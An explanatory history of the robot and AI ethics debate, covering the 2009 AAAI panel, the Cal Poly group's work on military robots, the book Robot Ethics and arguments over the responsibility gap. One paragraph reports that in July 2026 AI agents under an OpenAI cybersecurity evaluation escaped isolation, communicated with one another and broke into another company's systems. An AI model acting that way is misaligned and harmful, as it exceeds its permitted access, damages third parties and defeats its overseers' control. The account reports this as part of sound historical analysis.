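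Lin and colleagues had gone much further on responsibility than the panel did. They listed the people who might be to blame, from the designer through the procurement officer to the president, and devoted a chapter to legal precedents. The panel only identified liability as an issue that needed work, and described it in terms of costly errors, a description that fits a faulty medical program better than a massacre. Its interim report does not mention the responsibility gap that Sparrow described.

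They also differed on whom to consult. Lin and colleagues wanted policymakers, roboticists, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists from many countries to take part, with the general public as "a key stakeholder". The panel, which Horvitz had assembled as a group of computer scientists, recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, but its first subgroup saw the public mainly as people to educate. Lin and colleagues also wanted to act before "irrational public fears" could hold up research, so both groups were partly trying to manage public opinion, which narrows the difference between them. It is not obvious that either would have changed its plans if the public had said no.

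### How the panel's reassurance aged

Horvitz and Selman reported that scientists felt comfortable. They recommended explaining why, but their interim report does little to explain it. They referred to a final report that had not yet appeared, and a book on the singularity that reprinted the interim report in 2012 still included the sentence about the final report.

The 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* came with two replies. Itamar Arel thought the interim report reflected researchers' disappointment after decades of waiting for a breakthrough, which had led them to see AI as the narrow systems they already had. He thought a breakthrough might still come fairly soon, and gave deep learning, which processes information through many layers, as an example of promising work inspired by the brain. He warned that dismissing the more extreme scenarios could turn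 out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, whose reply was friendlier, agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought it was the best way to make a good outcome likely.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the panel's members had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. He credited much of the progress to deep learning, and noted that researchers had not predicted it and that many had given up on neural networks.

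This supports Arel's diagnosis. By Selman's account, researchers changed their minds because progress sped up, not because they heard a new argument about control, so their earlier comfort probably owed a lot to the field's slow pace. Slow progress is some evidence about the near future, but little evidence about whether people could control a much more capable machine. Selman found no consensus on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because self-driving cars need it too. He preferred safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI program to monitor it.

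Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that many of the panel's topics were too large for a single study. He proposed a century-long programme to Stanford University to continue the panel's work, and Stanford accepted it in June 2014. A standing committee would recruit a new study panel every five years, and Stanford would keep a public archive of the work.

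The list of topics now had separate headings for weapons and loss of control. The questions about weapons included how competition between countries might push them towards more autonomy. The 2009 panel had proposed telling people that the feared outcomes were unlikely, whereas Horvitz asked whether they were possible and how they might come about. But he still expected delays in putting useful AI to work, in hospitals for example, to outweigh the concerns that some people had raised.

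In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that agents supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another and that many had joined the attack. This was not an intelligence explosion, and it is debatable whether it was a large-scale loss of control, but it fits poorly with the confidence of 2009. The panel had pictured intelligent attacks on computers as the work of criminals and hostile governments. Lin and colleagues had treated hacking as a near-term danger and a machine escaping its limits by its own efforts as a distant one, but in this case the agents got past their limits and did the hacking themselves.

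## What did the group do next, and what did the book "Robot Ethics" add?

The group's first follow-up, *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), was mostly a shorter version of the Navy report. It reused the list of 24 challenges as a chapter in the collection *Ethics and Robotics*, and the same two Navy awards funded the chapter. Lin, Bekey and Abney left out the plan for a robot with a good soldier's character, along with most of the material on law and risk, and referred readers to the full report for those. The rest was a survey of problems that, they wrote, had no easy answers.

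One of these problems affects every weapon that fires by itself, such as the Phalanx gun, which already fires without anyone looking. As Lin and colleagues read them, the laws of war and the rules of engagement require "eyes on target", meaning that somebody sees the target, in person or through a camera, before the weapon fires. They give this as one reason for the general ban on land mines, which explode under whoever steps on them. But armies want autonomous robots partly because robots react faster than people, and they would lose that advantage if a person had to watch every shot.

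Lin and colleagues offer two defences of such weapons. The first is that the Phalanx is a last resort against a missile about to hit the ship, so its benefits more clearly outweigh its risks. The second is that well-tested target-recognition software is arguably "a proxy for human eyes". This second defence works if the rule exists only to ensure that weapons hit the right people. But if the rule also exists so that somebody decides on each particular attack and can answer for it, software finished beforehand is no substitute for that person, however accurate it is.

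In another of their examples, a robot enters a building that harbours terrorists, and a girl chasing a ball runs towards the robot. A soldier full of adrenaline might shoot her. Lin and colleagues think a robot would be less likely to shoot because it does not panic, and suggest that doing no worse than a soldier may be good enough for now. However, a robot that has mistaken her for an attacker will still shoot, so the example assumes an ability to recognise people, which critics such as Sharkey doubted robots had.

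Lin and colleagues also consider an argument for building these robots first, which is that a country with good morals could use its lead to stop them from spreading. They object that every country thinks it is the one with good morals. Because a ban by one country would only handicap that country, they conclude that a solution would probably need new treaties. This is the furthest they go in the chapter, and they again reject a moratorium on research.

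### Robots and soldiers come home

Lin's next article, "Military 2.0", discussed robots alongside drugs, implants and other ways of enhancing soldiers, as two routes to a better fighter. He was interested in "blowback", the unplanned effects of military technology on civilian life. Stanford CIS (2010), a centre at Stanford Law School that studies the internet and society, posted the article ahead of publication in the *Journal of Military Ethics*.

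Enhanced soldiers eventually leave the army. The United States had about 23 million veterans, roughly one adult in ten, and Lin asked what would happen to other people's job prospects if many of them came home with super-strength or a memory implant. He also asked whether the military should have to reverse such changes on discharge, and whether a veteran could refuse. Lin explored these questions further with Maxwell Mehlman and Abney in *Enhanced Warfighters* (2013), which cites the confusion over war robots as a reason to think about enhancement early.

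Robots could also be used at home, as guards and police. American law usually requires a warrant for a search but not for surveillance, and a robot that can detect a gun under a coat from across the street makes it hard to tell the two apart. Responsibility for a robot's mistakes would also change. International law excuses armies for some unintended killings, and weapons manufacturers escape much of their liability, but neither protection would cover a security robot that ran over a child in a car park. There would also be no field commander to blame, and blaming the commander was the Navy report's main answer to the responsibility gap.

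Lin also applied the group's definition of a robot more strictly. In 2010 he wrote that SWORDS, the armed machine in the disputed story from Iraq, was not properly a robot because it seemed to have no autonomy, as its manufacturer admitted. The Predator still qualified because it made some navigational decisions on its own. Lin's reading is consistent with the 2008 definition, but it means that one of the report's best-known warnings about robots concerned a machine that was not a robot.

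Lin also changed how he treated the objection that robots make war easier. He repeated the earlier reply that the same reasoning would condemn body armour and battlefield medicine. But he now presented the objection as suggesting that the technology should not be pursued, and he added a version that the earlier reply does not answer. When one country develops a weapon, others copy it and the advantage disappears. More than 40 other countries already had military robots. It is sensible for each country to arm itself, but all of them may then find it easier to fight. Lin called this a paradox and did not resolve it.

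By then he also had stronger doubts than those in the Navy report about whether a robot force could deter wars, and he pointed out that machine guns and cruise missiles had not obviously deterred anyone. Enemies might respond by attacking the people who control the robots. Predator pilots worked near Las Vegas, and as combatants they seemed to be lawful targets even at home with their families after a shift.

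The British Ministry of Defence raised the critics' worry in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, which warned that removing some of the horror of war might make war more likely. By then some of the critics wanted arms control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro had helped to found, met in Berlin in September 2010 and expressed deep concern about the spread of armed robots. Lin wrote that he was not calling for a moratorium, or even necessarily for limits. That is hard to reconcile with his own paradox, because if each country's sensible choice makes all of them worse off, an agreement to limit the weapons is the obvious thing to investigate.

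### A briefing for spies

In 2011 the group wrote for AI researchers. *Robot ethics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2011), an eight-page paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the uses of robots "from security to sex", as its abstract put it. Lin (2011) had posted that abstract as a preview in *Robot Ethics*. The paper sorted the problems into safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. It dropped the separate category that the Navy report had given to just war.

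That November, Lin returned to national security with a talk to American intelligence officials. In-Q-Tel, the venture-capital arm of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), hosted the talk, and The Atlantic published it on 14 December as *Drone-Ethics Briefing* (2011). In *My CIA briefing on robot ethics*, Lin (2011) wrote that In-Q-Tel wanted to hear about ethical surprises beyond the familiar worries over privacy and illegal assassination. He said the agencies did not want to be caught off guard by public criticism, which could derail programmes and lose them support abroad, though he thought many officials also cared about doing the right thing.

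In a passage that the journalist Antony Loewenstein reposted, Lin described scenarios 10 to 15 years ahead, the most disturbing of which involved interrogation. Monitoring a prisoner's vital signs during harsh questioning conflicts with a doctor's duty to do no harm, but a robot, which has taken no oath, could do it instead.

Lin and Shannon Ford later discussed many of the same issues in *I, Spy Robot*. They note that robot guards would not commit the kind of abuse that human guards committed at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. They add that the same lack of emotion makes robots well suited to torture, since a machine could inflict pain in a more controlled way. This weakens the hope, expressed in the Navy report, that unemotional robots would fight more lawfully. A robot without emotions will not abuse a prisoner out of revenge, but it will also not be sickened by an order to abuse one. Whether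 it behaves better than a soldier depends on its orders and on whether its programming lets it refuse them.

Lin and Ford also found a problem with accuracy. They cite a Red Cross guideline against weapons that kill more than 25% of their victims on the battlefield. A robot that hit only enemy fighters, and killed nearly all of them, would fully satisfy the rule of discrimination but far exceed that limit. The problem seems less serious than it first appears, because a robot that can aim so well could also aim to wound. Still, it shows that a more precise weapon is not automatically more humane. In their chapter, they also return to the robot that refuses to fire on a house, and again leave open whether it should obey.

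### The plan of the book

MIT Press released the group's largest work, *Robot Ethics*, in December 2011, with a 2012 publication date. Lin edited it with Abney and Bekey. Lin (2011) reproduced the preface and table of contents in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*. According to the preface, writing on the subject was scattered among journals, books, websites and the press. The editors wanted to collect expert opinion in one volume that students, policymakers and the public could follow.

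*Robot Ethics* has 22 chapters in eight parts. The editors wrote the first three chapters. Lin surveys the issues, Bekey surveys current robotics, and Abney provides a guide to ethical theory. The second part is about programming ethics into robots, the third about war, and the fourth about law. Later parts cover emotional attachment and sex, care and domestic service, and whether robots might deserve rights. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, wrote the epilogue with Abney.

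Many of the book's contributors had already taken part in the argument. Allen, Wallach and Asaro had advised on the Navy report. Sharkey and Sparrow, two of its main opponents, also contributed. Sharkey wrote one chapter on war and another, with Amanda Sharkey, on robot care. Including these critics is good evidence against any suspicion that the Navy-funded group invited only its friends.

Allen and Wallach used their chapter to reply to three years of criticism of *Moral Machines*. Its subtitle names two of the charges, that a moral machine is a contradiction in terms and that building one is an "abdication of human responsibility". The second charge is more damaging for military robots. Moral software is an extra safeguard if officers supervise the robot as closely as before, but if the army stops supervising the robot once the software is installed, the software makes things worse, even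 if it works fairly well. Better programming can't answer this charge because it concerns what people do once they have the machine.

The other two chapters on programming added to the moral theories on offer. James Hughes proposed a Buddhist approach, with compassionate AI and selfless robots, and Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor proposed a divine-command approach, in which right and wrong depend on what God commands. The Navy report's objection to altruistic machines does not apply to a robot that looks after the elderly instead of fighting, so moving away from war made some ideas usable again, though it did not bring agreement on a theory any closer.

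### War as one subject among many

Only three of the book's 22 chapters are in the part on war, which the editors called perhaps the most prominent and morally problematic use of robots. They presented law as another way of controlling military robots, and the legal part opens with a chapter on governance by Richard O'Meara, a retired general.

Sharkey's chapter, which comes first, contains his attack on the artificial conscience planned by Arkin, from whom the Navy report had borrowed its standard.

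Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello wrote about what happens when robots move from places without civilians to places with them. The Navy report had tried to put off that step by confining armed robots to zones of heavy fighting. The restriction delays the problem, but it gives an army little help in the wars it was fighting, where insurgents lived among farmers and shopkeepers. A robot that is safe only where no civilians remain has not learned to recognise them, and its record there is little evidence of how it would perform in a market.

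*Responsibility for military robots*, a chapter by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Lokhorst and van den Hoven (2012), addresses Sparrow's question about who is to blame. Asaro's chapter, "A Body to Kick, But Still No Soul to Damn", approaches the same question through law. Its title comes from an old complaint that corporations have neither a body to kick nor a soul to damn. Courts still hold corporations liable, mostly by making them pay. This is a promising model for compensating victims, but a fine is an ill-suited response to a massacre.

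The part on rights includes a chapter by Sparrow on whether machines can be people. His argument about killer robots had tied punishment to the capacity to suffer, so anyone who wants to blame the machine first has to address its moral status.

The group had raised the question of rights before. In *Robots in War*, Lin and colleagues cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and people would largely believe them. They thought the only guaranteed way to prevent robots from demanding legal equality was to forbid anything but a "slave morality", but admitted that countries had found such bans very hard to enforce. In 2008 they had used the same idea to argue that a commander would remain responsible for a robot's crimes. Both uses of the idea could fail if one country built a more independent robot.

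"Robot Ethics" has no chapter on machines that escape control, and none of its chapter titles mentions loss of control, rampancy or an intelligence explosion. The group had included robots running amok in its 2009 list of 24 challenges. The preface describes robot rights as the book's more distant but still plausible concern. Even for a general survey, which could hardly cover everything, it is odd to devote three chapters to rights and moral status and none to whether people could still switch the machines off.

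One published review, also titled *Robot Ethics*, called the book "thorough, thoughtful, and stimulating". The reviewer thought that technology always seems to outpace ethical reflection and that the contributors were trying to address it while it was still developing.

### November 2012

Within a year of the book's release, the debate about armed robots had become a debate about policy. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them. Its reasons included the difficulty of distinguishing civilians from fighters and the lack of anyone to hold accountable. In the same week, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not ban fully autonomous weapons.

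The directive's wording does not resolve the "eyes on target" problem, because a commander exercises judgement either by examining each target or by approving a robot for a particular valley for a week without supervising it further. The Pentagon kept this wording when it revised the directive in 2023. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014.

The Cal Poly group had written about nearly all of these issues by 2012, but so had Sharkey, Asaro and Sparrow, who were more willing to ask for limits. The overlap is therefore poor evidence that the group influenced either document. Its contact with the intelligence agencies is better documented, but an invitation to speak is not evidence that anyone later changed a programme.

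Lin kept writing about the subject for a wider audience. "Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?", a later article of his listed by Nextgov, has a summary warning against applying a human standard to "mere tools". This fits the group's view that a robot with a "slave morality" is a tool, but it fits less well with the group's test for deployment, which was whether a robot made no more mistakes than a typical soldier. Engineers do not usually consider a tool safe just because it performs no worse than a person.

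### Philosophers keep arguing with Sparrow

Some of Sparrow's later critics accepted his premise that someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war, and looked for someone to take the blame. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots did, which they call "blank check" responsibility.

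If a general formally accepts responsibility for a fleet of robots and one of them shoots a family at a checkpoint, the general can't complain of being punished unfairly. This deals with Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for choices they did not make. But a person can agree to take the blame without being at fault. The relatives would know who had agreed to be punished, but still not who decided on the killing or why.

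The law offers a similar remedy in strict liability, which holds people liable for harm whether or not they were at fault. Cogley reports in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that the legal philosopher John Danaher raised the possibility of applying it to commanding officers. This might make officers more careful about using robots. Danaher also worried that if punishing a robot did not satisfy people's desire to see somebody suffer for an atrocity, they might scapegoat an innocent programmer. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses other legal doctrines that the scholar Neha Jain has examined for the same purpose.

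Cogley himself would blame the robot, the option that most people find absurd. He argues that fixed rules are not enough to deal with human behaviour, so a useful military robot would have to learn from its mistakes. Since people teach one another partly by criticism, he says, the robot would need to respond to blame. He calls the internal state that makes it revise its judgements "machine guilt", and thinks engineers could build it without giving the robot any capacity for pain. He admits that such robots are a long way off.

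In his view, whether it would make sense to punish such a robot depends on the purpose of punishment. If the purpose is to prevent a repetition, correcting the robot may be enough. If it is to make a wrongdoer suffer, a robot that feels nothing can't be punished, and Sparrow's objection stands. Cogley's robot would also be harder to fit into the Navy report's scheme than a simpler one, because its test results would go out of date whenever someone reprimanded it.

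Sparrow later added a different objection, that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for the enemy soldiers they kill. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in *Ethics & International Affairs*, argues that these weapons are no different in this from those that armies already accept, such as artillery shells and mines. The argument has the same weakness as the comparison with body armour. It shows that Sparrow cannot condemn robots and excuse mines, but he could condemn both, and many governments have already banned mines.
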